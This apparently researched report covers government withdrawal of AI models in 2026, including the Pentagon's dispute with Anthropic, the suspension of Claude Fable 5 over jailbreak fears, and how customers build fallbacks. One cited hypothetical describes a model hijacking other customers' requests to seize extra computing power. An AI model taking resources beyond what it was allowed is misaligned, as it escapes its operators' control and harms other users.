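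The Pentagon answered that the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans and that its own policies restrict autonomous weapons, so it did not need to promise a supplier anything. It also objected to depending on Anthropic's permission, which would make the tool hard for a commander to rely on in an emergency. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him in December that the department would have to call in real time to get an exception to either limit.

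Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce the limits, which were terms in a contract, and it could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

### A ban with six months of continued service

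On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that using the Act would have implied that the company was essential to national security, not a threat to it.

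Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies "like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period. Hegseth then announced that military contractors could not do business with Anthropic, but that it would keep serving the Pentagon "for a period of no more than six months". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

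The Pentagon had in effect given itself a transition period, but civilian agencies mostly cut off Claude at once. The General Services Administration suspended it on the government's shared AI platform the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which organisations normally do before losing a model.

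More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic about the ban, according to records from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. One partner moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a rival model, although the FDA is not a military agency.

The Pentagon had little need to force Anthropic to keep supplying it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, and after the ban he said it was a priority that troops not be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations". The case therefore doesn't show whether a government could make an unwilling developer keep a model running.

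### Why the Pentagon could not stop at once

The United States began strikes on Iran the day after the announcement, and CBS News reported that the military used Claude in them. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of BBC reporting, reports that the Pentagon had built Claude deeply into its work. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs for the Pentagon. Analysts used Maven to review satellite images and drone footage. The data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers.

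OpenAI became a replacement supplier within hours, announcing a deal for classified work on the evening of the ban, but putting its models to use took longer. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before they approve it for operations, and a rival's model would presumably need similar checks. Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting before it was cleared to support classified work.

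The Pentagon could keep using Claude during this work because it had its own copies. After Anthropic supplied a model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" it. Continuing the service therefore mainly meant letting the military go on using models it already had, and perhaps helping with problems. With an ordinary hosted model, someone would have had to keep servers running to answer every request.

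This arrangement protected the Pentagon from a sudden withdrawal better than any notice period could, but it removed most of Anthropic's options for dealing with a fault. If Anthropic had discovered that the military's version of Claude behaved dangerously, it could have warned the Pentagon and offered a new model, but it could not have blocked a user, filtered an output or turned off the old model.

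### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US President make a company accept orders that he considers necessary for national defence and fill them before its other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Wilful refusal is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

The Act covers services as well as goods, so the government could probably use it to keep a hosted model running. If the government ordered a year's access to a named model, the developer would have to postpone that model's retirement for the government, whatever its published schedule. If serving the military first left the developer short of servers, other customers' services, such as the insurer's claims assistant, could slow down or stop. The insurer probably couldn't claim damages, because the Act protects companies from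 liability for what they do to comply with it.

It is less clear that the Act could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without the two limits, as Hegseth wanted. Under the Commerce Department's rules for these priority orders, a company may refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, or an order for something it does not sell. Anthropic could have pointed out that its terms with the military had always included both limits. The government could have replied that a restriction on military operations is not an ordinary term of sale.

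Dropping the limits from the contract would not have required any change to Claude Gov. But Claude also learns in training to refuse some requests. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into such refusals in 2025 while using the commercial version. A model trained to refuse nothing would be a new product, so an order to create one would be harder to justify under these rules than an order to keep supplying an existing model.

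Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation instead, so the courts did not have to decide how far the Act reaches. The most worrying use of the Act for safety would be against a developer that wanted to withdraw a hosted model because it had found a serious fault. The developer would have to persuade the government to release it from the order, or risk prosecution by shutting the model down anyway.

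### The phase-out ran late

The 180 days ended on 1 September, but on 11 September the Pentagon was still preparing to move its classified work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon was using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence in the week before it stopped. In early October a spokesperson confirmed that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

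The Pentagon missed its own deadline for removing Claude by about a month and did not explain why. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, told the BBC that Claude was hard to remove because it was deeply integrated with Maven. Programmers in Kim's study were usually late in replacing their old models too, even with around six months' notice, but those models stopped working on the shutdown date. The Pentagon could keep using Claude after its deadline because it had set the date itself and held its own copies.

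The delay also casts doubt on the claim that Claude was dangerous to use. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out in its court filings that the Pentagon was banning contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to supply it for months. But the Pentagon might reasonably have trusted the copies it was already using, which it had tested and which could not change by themselves, and feared only what Anthropic would supply next.

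But the government still used new models. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, after the designation, and Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon staff used Claude tools, including Mythos models, throughout the dispute.

### Two courts reached different results

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the bans on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public and had denied it a fair procedure. The government had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but it produced no evidence that this was technically possible and later dropped most of the argument.

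Lin's decisions did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Her March order expressly allowed it to move to other suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the other law. It weighed financial harm to one company against interference with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. The Pentagon could therefore continue removing Claude.

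On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. The rulings differ partly because the laws are worded differently, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might "sabotage" or "subvert" a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to do certain tasks, even if its motives are good. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

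The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin attributed the action to Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit attributed it to the company's refusal to accept the "all lawful uses" term. The majority noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic publicly called for safety limits.

Neither case is finished. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the Washington case. They had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they would probably agree, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can exclude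 Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' defence work, but the Washington ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using it.

### Could the power to withdraw a model count against its supplier?

National Law Review warns that the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to ordinary commercial features. A company that sells software over the internet can usually cut off a customer that doesn't pay. On this reading, the Pentagon could call such a company a supply-chain risk because it can deny the government access.

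The same reasoning would apply to a developer that can suspend a hosted model for safety, though this is the publication's own extension of the ruling, which dealt with restrictions that Anthropic had deliberately trained into Claude. A later court might well treat a rarely used emergency power differently. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that the majority's interpretation would let the government designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes.

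Defenders of the Pentagon see a supplier's power to restrict a model as an operational problem. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the supplier of an essential model keeps control over its lawful uses. That is a reasonable concern for an army in combat. But if the government penalises suppliers for being able to withdraw a model, developers that want its business will have a reason to give up that ability. The irrevocable licence in the General Services Administration's March draft clause would also limit developers' ability to withdraw a model.

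The ruling can also affect customers outside the military. Contractors may not use Claude "as part of the performance of" a covered contract, and National Law Review notes that it is unclear whether this includes using an accounting tool that runs on Claude. Some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. If the insurer's software company also sold to the Pentagon, it might switch the claims assistant to another model, even though Anthropic was still willing to supply Claude.

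### The order to stop

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, three days after the rollout of Claude Fable 5 began. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic had given it to a much smaller group of customers.

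According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Besides stopping shipments of weapons and sensitive technology abroad, export controls can treat giving a foreigner in the United States access to technology as an export, which is why the order applied to people inside the country.

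To obey the US government's order while keeping Fable 5 and Mythos 5 available to Americans, Anthropic would have had to check every user's nationality, according to ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models*. It had no system for doing that, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

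Checking the nationality of Anthropic's account holders would not have been enough to exclude foreign nationals. If an American insurer used an assistant that a software company had built on Fable 5, Anthropic would see requests from the software company's account and could not tell whether the claims handler using the assistant was Canadian. The software company might not know either. An insurer in Paris would have lost access even if Anthropic could have identified every user, because nearly all its staff would be foreign nationals.

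### How access came back

The suspension ended in stages:

- In the last full week of June, the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.
- On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed it.
- By 1 July, Fable 5 was available worldwide again.

Fable 5 had been unavailable for about 19 of the 22 days since its rollout began. The first companies and agencies to regain access formed a group similar to the approved list that O'Brien and colleagues had described. If the government had drawn up such a list before issuing the order, they might have kept their access throughout.

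According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release so that they could look for weaknesses, and to assign research teams to the government's priorities. It said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks (methods of getting around a model's safeguards) and a shared plan for responding to them. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Bove presents the promises as part of Anthropic's announcement, so it is unclear whether the government made them a condition of lifting the controls.

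Customers may have received no compensation for the lost time. Anthropic apologised in its statement of 12 June but offered no credit or refund. Standard contracts usually treat a government order as force majeure.

There is also little direct evidence of harm to customers. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies that had built Fable 5 into their products might face interruptions, but gave no examples. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people", but few businesses could have come to depend on it in three days.

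Software that automatically adopts the latest model was especially exposed to the suspension. Developers often choose this setting to avoid being left on a model about to retire, but in June it could have moved an application onto Fable 5 just before that model was suspended. Greenberg Traurig also advised companies to check whether any cloud service was still sending their requests to the suspended models. If so, a company with foreign staff might break the law just by leaving its software running.

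### Was the June order proportionate?

The government said hostile users might jailbreak the models and use them to attack computer systems. According to Anthropic, the directive gave no details of the concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic reviewed what it believed was the report behind the order. In that report, someone asked Fable 5 to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor weaknesses that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

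Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers could hardly release new models. It planned to keep jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop and to watch for attacks, and it had started storing Fable customers' data for 30 days to study them.

This argument is strong if Anthropic described the evidence correctly, but Anthropic had a commercial interest in keeping the model on sale. The government may also have had information that it did not share. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which gets around a model's safeguards very broadly, and a same-day withdrawal could be justified then. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process.

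The order fitted its stated purpose poorly. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, yet the order would have let every American keep access if Anthropic had been able to identify its users' nationalities. The government should have restricted Americans too if the danger was serious, and banning every foreign customer was excessive if it was slight. Fear of foreign intelligence services would explain the focus on nationality, but a capable service could probably get an American's account.

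The promises Anthropic made when Fable 5 returned mostly concern future models and industry standards. Bove reports no repair to Fable 5's safeguards that would explain why the model had become safe enough by 1 July. This makes the original ban look less necessary, although officials may have learned more about the jailbreak during those two weeks.

Bove also cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted. A developer with paying customers and an upcoming stock market listing has strong reasons not to withdraw its best model, so the public needs someone else to be able to order a withdrawal when the developer's judgement is wrong. In June, a Commerce Department order took a widely used model offline within hours, but the department did not show that it had good evidence for the order.

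### Notice promises do not bind a government

Anthropic's 60-day notice period covers only retirement and did not protect customers from the June suspension. A longer or broader promise would not have helped them, because a developer's promises do not allow it to disobey a lawful order. OpenAI makes this explicit by including an exception for compliance.

The Pentagon could arrange for its own service to continue because it was both the customer and the authority giving the order. The insurer can't do that. It can ask for a contract that shares the cost of a suspension, but its real protection is to have an alternative ready. After the June order, some companies began to plan for second providers.

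A government could protect customers better without giving up the power to stop a dangerous model. It could let critical users keep access from the first day where that is safe, or give everyone a few weeks when the danger is distant. It could also limit its orders to what a developer can carry out. The June directive was broader in effect than in wording because it relied on a distinction that Anthropic could not apply.

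An order to keep supplying a model also needs an exception for safety faults. Hegseth's announcement contained none, and Trump had threatened Anthropic with prosecution if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. The lack of an exception mattered little in 2026, because the Pentagon held its own copies and Anthropic was willing to help. If a government gave the same order for a hosted model, the developer would need the right to suspend the model first and explain afterwards, as contractors could under the emergency rule in the June draft of the federal contract clause.

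## Fallback arrangements for when a model goes away

Having a good fallback ready protects the insurer however the model is withdrawn, even by a sudden government order. It does this without obliging the developer to keep a dangerous model running, so it also makes a safety pause less disruptive. The table compares five kinds of fallback.

| Fallback | Who prepares it | How soon it can take over | What the insurer loses |
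|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same developer | The developer | Minutes, if the older model is still running | Whatever the newer model did better |
| Continued access for an approved list | The developer and the customers on the list | At once | Nothing if it is on the list, everything if not |
| Another provider's model, through a gateway | The software company | Seconds | Accuracy on some kinds of claim |
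| Open-weight model | The software company or the insurer | Minutes if servers are ready, otherwise days or weeks | Accuracy on some kinds of claim, and the cost of idle servers |
| Ordinary software or staff | The insurer | The same day, if enough trained staff remain | Speed |

### Older models and approved lists

A developer can move users back to an older model by redirecting their requests to it. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer learns that someone is using its model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer keeps the model available to safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

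Going back to the older model could suit the insurer well if the claims assistant ran on it until a few months ago, because the insurer would already have tested that model on its own claims. The software company should therefore keep the old instructions and test results after each migration. An insurer that bought the assistant more recently would be using a model it had never checked.

An approved list is hard to prepare because the developer has to know who its critical users are. The developer can see the software company's account, but that account might serve both a hospital and a florist. The software company would need to give its critical customers separate accounts and tell the developer which accounts those are.

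Another hypothetical incident from O'Brien and colleagues shows how both arrangements can fail. A user asks a model to develop an antiviral drug, and the model hijacks other customers' requests to get more computing power. An automatic safeguard cuts off everyone except a few essential customers, who still get irrelevant answers to about 15% of their requests until the developer's security team shuts the model down completely. The developer then refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked whether that model might do the same.

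An approved customer list can work when the danger comes from other users, but it leaves the most critical customers exposed when the model itself is faulty. An older model is a safe replacement only if it doesn't have the same fault.

### Switching to another provider

A gateway is software that forwards each of an application's requests to a preferred model provider. If that provider returns an error or takes too long, the gateway tries the next one on its list. Few applications in Kim's study had a gateway.

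Switching to a new model takes seconds, but making the application work properly with it can take much longer. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of their companies had replaced the model in a working application. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering and only 13% needed almost none. In 45% of cases, performance fell and the company had to rework the application, or it went back to the old model.

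The consultancy Bain reports that 58% of survey respondents who had attempted a migration said it failed or took far more effort than expected. The survey did not cover whether they used gateways, so it can't show whether gateways reduce the work. But a gateway changes only where requests go, while much of the difficulty comes from software that engineers have tailored to one model. PayPal, for example, decided to rely less on fine-tuning partly because it had to repeat the training for every new model.

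The insurer therefore has to check the second model before an emergency. The insurer's 112-day process applies to both the standby and the main model, so if each model lasts a year, it has to run two checks a year. It also has to approve how the second provider handles claim files. The software company should regularly send some real claims to the standby to notice changes and to avoid losing access under a rule like Bedrock's 15-day limit for Legacy models.

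#### When the gateway itself fails

Gateways can also lose the earlier part of a conversation when they switch models. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) simulated 750 failures that forced a conversation to move from an OpenAI model to a Claude model. The new model correctly recalled a fact from the beginning of the conversation 99.2% of the time when the paper's gateway forwarded the whole conversation, but never when it forwarded only the last message.

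Pandey and Singh work for a gateway company, and the second result is weaker evidence against its competitors than it appears. They present forwarding only the last message as standard practice, but they also write that LiteLLM, a popular gateway, forwards the identical request, which in the format they tested already contains the whole conversation.

A bug they found during development would worry an insurer more. With 100 conversations running at once, their test software mixed up pieces of different conversations, and the success rate fell to about 28%. They warn that a gateway that stores conversations could have the same bug. In a claims assistant, one policyholder's details might appear in another's letter.

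Some faults appear only when a provider is already having problems. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a bug in the LiteLLM gateway's counter, which keeps requests within a provider's limit. After certain errors the counter did not go back down, so the gateway could keep refusing requests after the provider had recovered. Two of the five faults the paper catalogues produced no error. In one of these, the gateway merged a model's separate instructions to other software into a single garbled instruction and reported success.

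A software company that tests its gateway only while every provider is working would miss such bugs. To catch them, it needs to block its main provider under a realistic load and read some of the answers that come back.

### Running an open-weight model

An open-weight model is the only AI fallback in the table that no developer can withdraw. The software company or the insurer chooses a model, checks its licence, downloads the weights, adapts the instructions and tests the results on old claims. It then has to keep servers ready or arrange to rent them at short notice.

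The loss of quality depends on the task, and Verint saw no overall loss with Qwen3-32B. An insurer whose assistant relies on the newest closed model might lose more, particularly on long or complicated files. The insurer could limit this loss by giving the open-weight model only simple claims and passing the rest to staff.

Falling back on a model with downloadable weights usually fails for lack of preparation. A company that has downloaded the weights but has no suitable servers can't use them, and renting servers will be hardest when many others want them too. If the company relies on a hosting provider instead, the provider can retire the model. Someone also has to install security fixes and notice when the model malfunctions, because no developer monitors a copy on the company's own machines.

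After the June 2026 suspension, a security specialist quoted in IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* suggested that companies consider a mix of frontier, older and open-weight models. The mix helps only if each model can do the same job. An insurer that used a new model for claims and an open-weight one for marketing would have no fallback for either.

### Ordinary software and staff

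The insurer might still have the letter templates and the simple program it used before it bought the assistant. The program can check a claim against the policy's limits and fill in a template, but it cannot read a plumber's estimate or judge whether a customer's account is consistent, so claims handlers have to do the rest.

Suppose a claim takes a handler 40 minutes with the assistant and an hour without it, and 6,000 claims arrive during an 18-day suspension. If the insurer employs just enough people to handle them with the assistant, its staff have 4,000 hours available and can finish only 4,000 claims without it, so the other 2,000 wait. The insurer can make this much less harmful by deciding beforehand which claims to handle first, such as those from people whose homes are uninhabitable.

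The calculation assumes that handlers can still do the job without the assistant. A handler hired after the assistant arrived may never have written a decision letter from scratch, and an experienced one may be out of practice. Handlers also get less practice the more reliable the assistant is.

Practice takes relatively little time. With 20 working days a month, the insurer receives 500 claims a day. One day a month without the assistant would take about 167 extra hours, or 2.5% of its handlers' monthly working time. The insurer would also learn how long a claim takes without the assistant, which it otherwise has to guess.

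Staff may be the only fallback when the company that supplies the application fails. In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district introduced Ed, a chatbot for students and parents built by AllHere. By July, AllHere had furloughed most of its staff and the chatbot was off, according to IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?*. If the insurer's software company collapsed in the same way, the insurer would probably lose both the gateway and the tested standby model.

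### The AI Resilience Gap framework

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) offers financial firms a way to decide which of their AI systems need a fallback. Shelby argues that most AI rules concern safety, fairness and accuracy, and that a system can meet all three standards and still leave a firm helpless if its supplier disappears. British and European rules on operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep important services going through a disruption) already cover AI, but Shelby thinks many firms have not applied them to it.

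The framework has five steps:

1. List every AI component that each important service depends on, including those inside purchased products.
2. Sort these components into tiers by how critical they are and how easily the firm could do without them.
3. Decide how wrong the answers can become, as well as how long the service can be down, before it counts as having failed.
4. Provide a fallback for everything above the lowest tier, and practise using it.
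5. Add up the firm's dependence on each provider across all its services.

For the second step, Shelby calls a component "substitutable" if another model could replace it within a reasonable time, "degradable" if a simpler system or people could take over, and "irreducible" if nothing could. The last column below shows how these tiers apply to the insurer.

| Tier | Component | What the firm should do | Example |
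|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical and irreducible | Tell the board, plan an exit and work on creating a substitute | The claims assistant, if too few trained handlers remain |
| 2 | Critical, but substitutable or degradable | Set limits for running without it and rehearse the fallback | The claims assistant, with enough trained handlers |
| 3 | Not critical, but irreducible | Monitor it, and make sure it does not become critical | A tool that looks for trends in old claims |
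| 4 | Not critical and substitutable | Apply ordinary checks | A tool that summarises meetings |

The claims assistant can move from Tier 2 to Tier 1 without any change to the model. In a similar case described by Shelby, a firm uses an AI assistant for customer service but keeps a staffed contact centre. If the firm later shrinks the contact centre to save money, it loses its fallback, perhaps without anyone recording the change. In another example, a firm replaces its rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model and then scraps the old rules. Keeping those rules up to date would have kept the model out of Tier 1.

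The third step covers failures that a gateway would miss because the model is still answering. The insurer could test the assistant every day on a fresh sample of 100 old claims with known answers. Suppose the assistant normally gets 95% right, and the insurer switches to its fallback if it makes 11 or more errors in a day's test. If errors are independent, there would be a false alarm on about 1% of days. If accuracy fell to 85%, the test would detect it on about 90% of days. Smaller declines would take longer to detect. Shelby acknowledges that this monitoring is harder when the firm uses a model through someone else's service, since the provider can change the model without notice.

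#### Is an unresourced fallback worth anything?

Shelby's central claim is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Firms routinely name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby counts it as protection only if the people are in post, can still do the work without AI, and practise often enough to keep that ability.

That is a sound test of whether a firm can carry on as normal, and the insurer above would fail it. It would be dangerous for the insurer to plan on handling all 6,000 claims, but it could still process two-thirds of them. A written plan that sets out the shortfall and which claims go first has some value even before the insurer hires anyone.

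The framework is a proposal, and Shelby's examples are invented, so there is no evidence yet that firms using it recover faster. Assigning its tiers also takes judgement. A manager who wants to avoid the work Tier 1 requires has a reason to call a fallback workable, and only a rehearsal would show that it isn't.

### How many companies have a working fallback?

Some of the best evidence comes from APRA, Australia's financial regulator, which itself examined AI use at selected large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025 (APRA, 2026). FinTech Global's *Australian regulator flags AI risks for financial firms* reports that some firms relied heavily on one provider for several uses of AI and had gaps in their contingency plans. Insurance Journal (2026) adds that firms relied too much on vendors' presentations without properly examining risks such as the effect on critical operations.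 *AI Governance for Financial Services in 2026*, a vendor's summary of the findings, says that few firms had tested a way to leave or replace their provider.

Surveys suggest that plans are common but that many would not work smoothly. The open-source software company Red Hat surveyed 500 IT decision-makers in five European countries. ITPro's *UK firms accelerate ‘sovereign AI’ plans* reports that 67% of the British companies had an exit strategy in case their main AI provider restricted access, but 43% of those still expected moderate to significant disruption to their business. About 38% of all the British companies therefore had a plan and did not expect that much disruption.

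Having several AI vendors is weak evidence that a company is ready to lose one. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* describes an early 2026 IBM survey of 1,000 senior executives, in which 73% said their companies deliberately used more than one AI vendor. Yet 81% said a seven-day outage at a vendor would cause severe or critical disruption. Many of these companies had several vendors because different departments had chosen their own, which does not give any one department a substitute. IBM sells services that address this problem, so it benefits from alarming results.

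There is less evidence on testing. Keepit, a backup company, surveyed 301 IT decision-makers about recovery plans for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. CFOtech UK's *Keepit survey finds gap in AI disaster recovery plans* (2026) reports that 94% were confident their plans covered such systems, while Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports that 52% had doubts about this. At least 46% must have given both answers, so neither figure reliably measures readiness. Only 32% tested their plans monthly. Those tests concern recovering data and systems after a disaster, so a company could pass them without ever having tried to work without its model.

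European insurers may be less exposed than these figures suggest. In its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) of 347 insurers, the EU's insurance regulator, EIOPA, found that nearly two-thirds used generative AI, but most were still trying it out. Most of these companies probably still have staff who know how to work without it. Keeping those skills is much easier than rebuilding them later, so an insurer should decide how many trained handlers it needs before it lets the assistant take over the work.

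### When everyone needs the same fallback

A fallback that works for one company can fail when thousands need it at once. Suppose three providers serve the whole market. One handles 40% of requests, and the other two handle 30% each, with enough spare servers to take 20% more than they do now. If the largest provider fails, each rival can take on another 6% of the market's requests (20% of 30%). Together they absorb 12%, which is 30% of the displaced demand, and the remaining 28% of the market's requests go unserved.

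More generally, if the failed provider has a share *s* of the market and its rivals can each handle a fraction *h* more than their current load, they can absorb *h*(1 − *s*)/*s* of the displaced demand, up to all of it. With 20% headroom:

| Failed provider's market share | Displaced demand its rivals can absorb |
|---|---|
| 10% | All |
| 20% | 80% |
| 30% | 47% |
| 40% | 30% |
| 50% | 20% |

If a provider with 40% of the market failed, its two rivals would need spare capacity equal to 67% of their current load to absorb all of its demand. This assumes that every customer can use either rival equally well and that the failure does not happen at the busiest time of day.

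The insurer's gateway would therefore be more useful when a small provider fails than when the largest one does. Rivals short of capacity would probably serve their existing customers first. The insurer could reserve capacity with a second provider, but it would pay for that capacity all year and might use it for only a few days.

Badly designed retry software makes the shortage worse. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh sent 100 simultaneous conversations to a fallback that accepted 15 requests a minute. Perfectly spaced requests would have taken nearly seven minutes to serve. The software retried each rejected request every two seconds, making up to 3,000 attempts a minute, and the fallback stayed unavailable until the gateway crashed. The researchers fixed this by making the software wait about twice as long after each failure, up to 30 seconds, plus a random fraction of a second so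 that the retries did not all arrive together. This lets the fallback work at full capacity but does not increase that capacity.

#### Shared causes of failure

Two providers can also fail for the same reason. Suppose each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would be down at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if both run in the same cloud region, and that region fails 0.1% of the time, those failures alone would take both down for nearly nine hours a year. The insurer may not know where its providers rent their servers. In *APRA's AI letter*, the law firm MinterEllison advises firms to map "fourth parties" (their suppliers' own suppliers) and to test their substitution and fallback plans.

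A safety problem can also affect several companies at once. If a new jailbreak works on all their models, they might have to restrict access on the same day. O'Brien and colleagues expect the industry and regulators to discuss this possibility after a serious attack on one model. A government order could also cover every model above a certain level of ability.

Shelby compares wide reliance on a few models to a monoculture, in which one disease can destroy the whole crop. No firm can see how many others rely on the same fallback, but British regulators could under a scheme that lets the Treasury designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system. The scheme puts designated suppliers under direct supervision. In July 2026, Shelby still expected major AI and cloud companies to be designated.

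The insurer can at least choose fallbacks that are unlikely to fail together. A hosted model from a second developer covers an outage at the first, and an open-weight model on the insurer's own servers covers the loss of a cloud platform. If a fault makes all these models unsafe to use, the insurer has only its old software and the handlers who can still settle a claim without AI.

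## How compute and suppliers limit what a developer can keep running

A developer that promises to keep a model available needs other companies' help to keep that promise. Running the model takes computing capacity, or compute, which includes chips, data centres and electricity. Most developers rent much of their compute from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When compute is scarce, a developer has to choose which models to run, and if a supplier cuts it off, the developer may have to choose quickly.

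### What an unused model costs

A hosted model can answer quickly only if its weights are loaded into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations. A large model is too big for one chip, so each copy occupies several. The developer needs a second copy in case the first fails. It usually also keeps copies in several regions, so customers get fast answers and an outage in one place doesn't stop the service everywhere.

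Suppose one copy of a model takes 8 chips, and the developer keeps two copies in each of three regions, for a total of 48 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, they cost $96 an hour, or about $840,000 a year, even if no one sends a request.

The insurer's assistant handles 120,000 claims a year at 15 cents each, which brings in $18,000. If the insurer were the model's last customer, each claim would cost the developer about $7 in rent. The developer would need about 47 customers of that size just to pay for the chips. It could save money by keeping fewer copies:

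| How the developer keeps the old model | Chips | Yearly rent |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies in each of three regions | 48 | $840,960 |
| Two copies in one region | 16 | $280,320 |
| One copy, with no spare | 8 | $140,160 |
| One set of chips shared by ten old models | 8 for all ten | $14,016 per model |

The second row is a rough estimate of what a customer might pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its retirement. On these assumptions, the insurer would pay about 16 times its current bill.

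### Does every extra model add the same cost?

Anthropic gives no figures to support its claim that costs grow "roughly linearly" with the number of models it keeps available. A simple formula shows what the claim could mean:

total cost = *F* × *n* + *c* × *q*

Here *n* is the number of models, *F* is the fixed cost of keeping one loaded, *q* is the total number of requests and *c* is the cost of answering one. If every model stays loaded, adding one raises the total cost by *F*, as Anthropic says. The cost of answering requests stays the same if customers spread the same number of requests over more models.

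In the illustration, the fixed part is small for a company of Anthropic's size. In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 18 model names that were still in service. At $840,960 each, they would cost about $15 million a year, even if none shared chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. Idle chips would make up a tenth of that spending only if each of the 18 models tied up about 1,500 of them.

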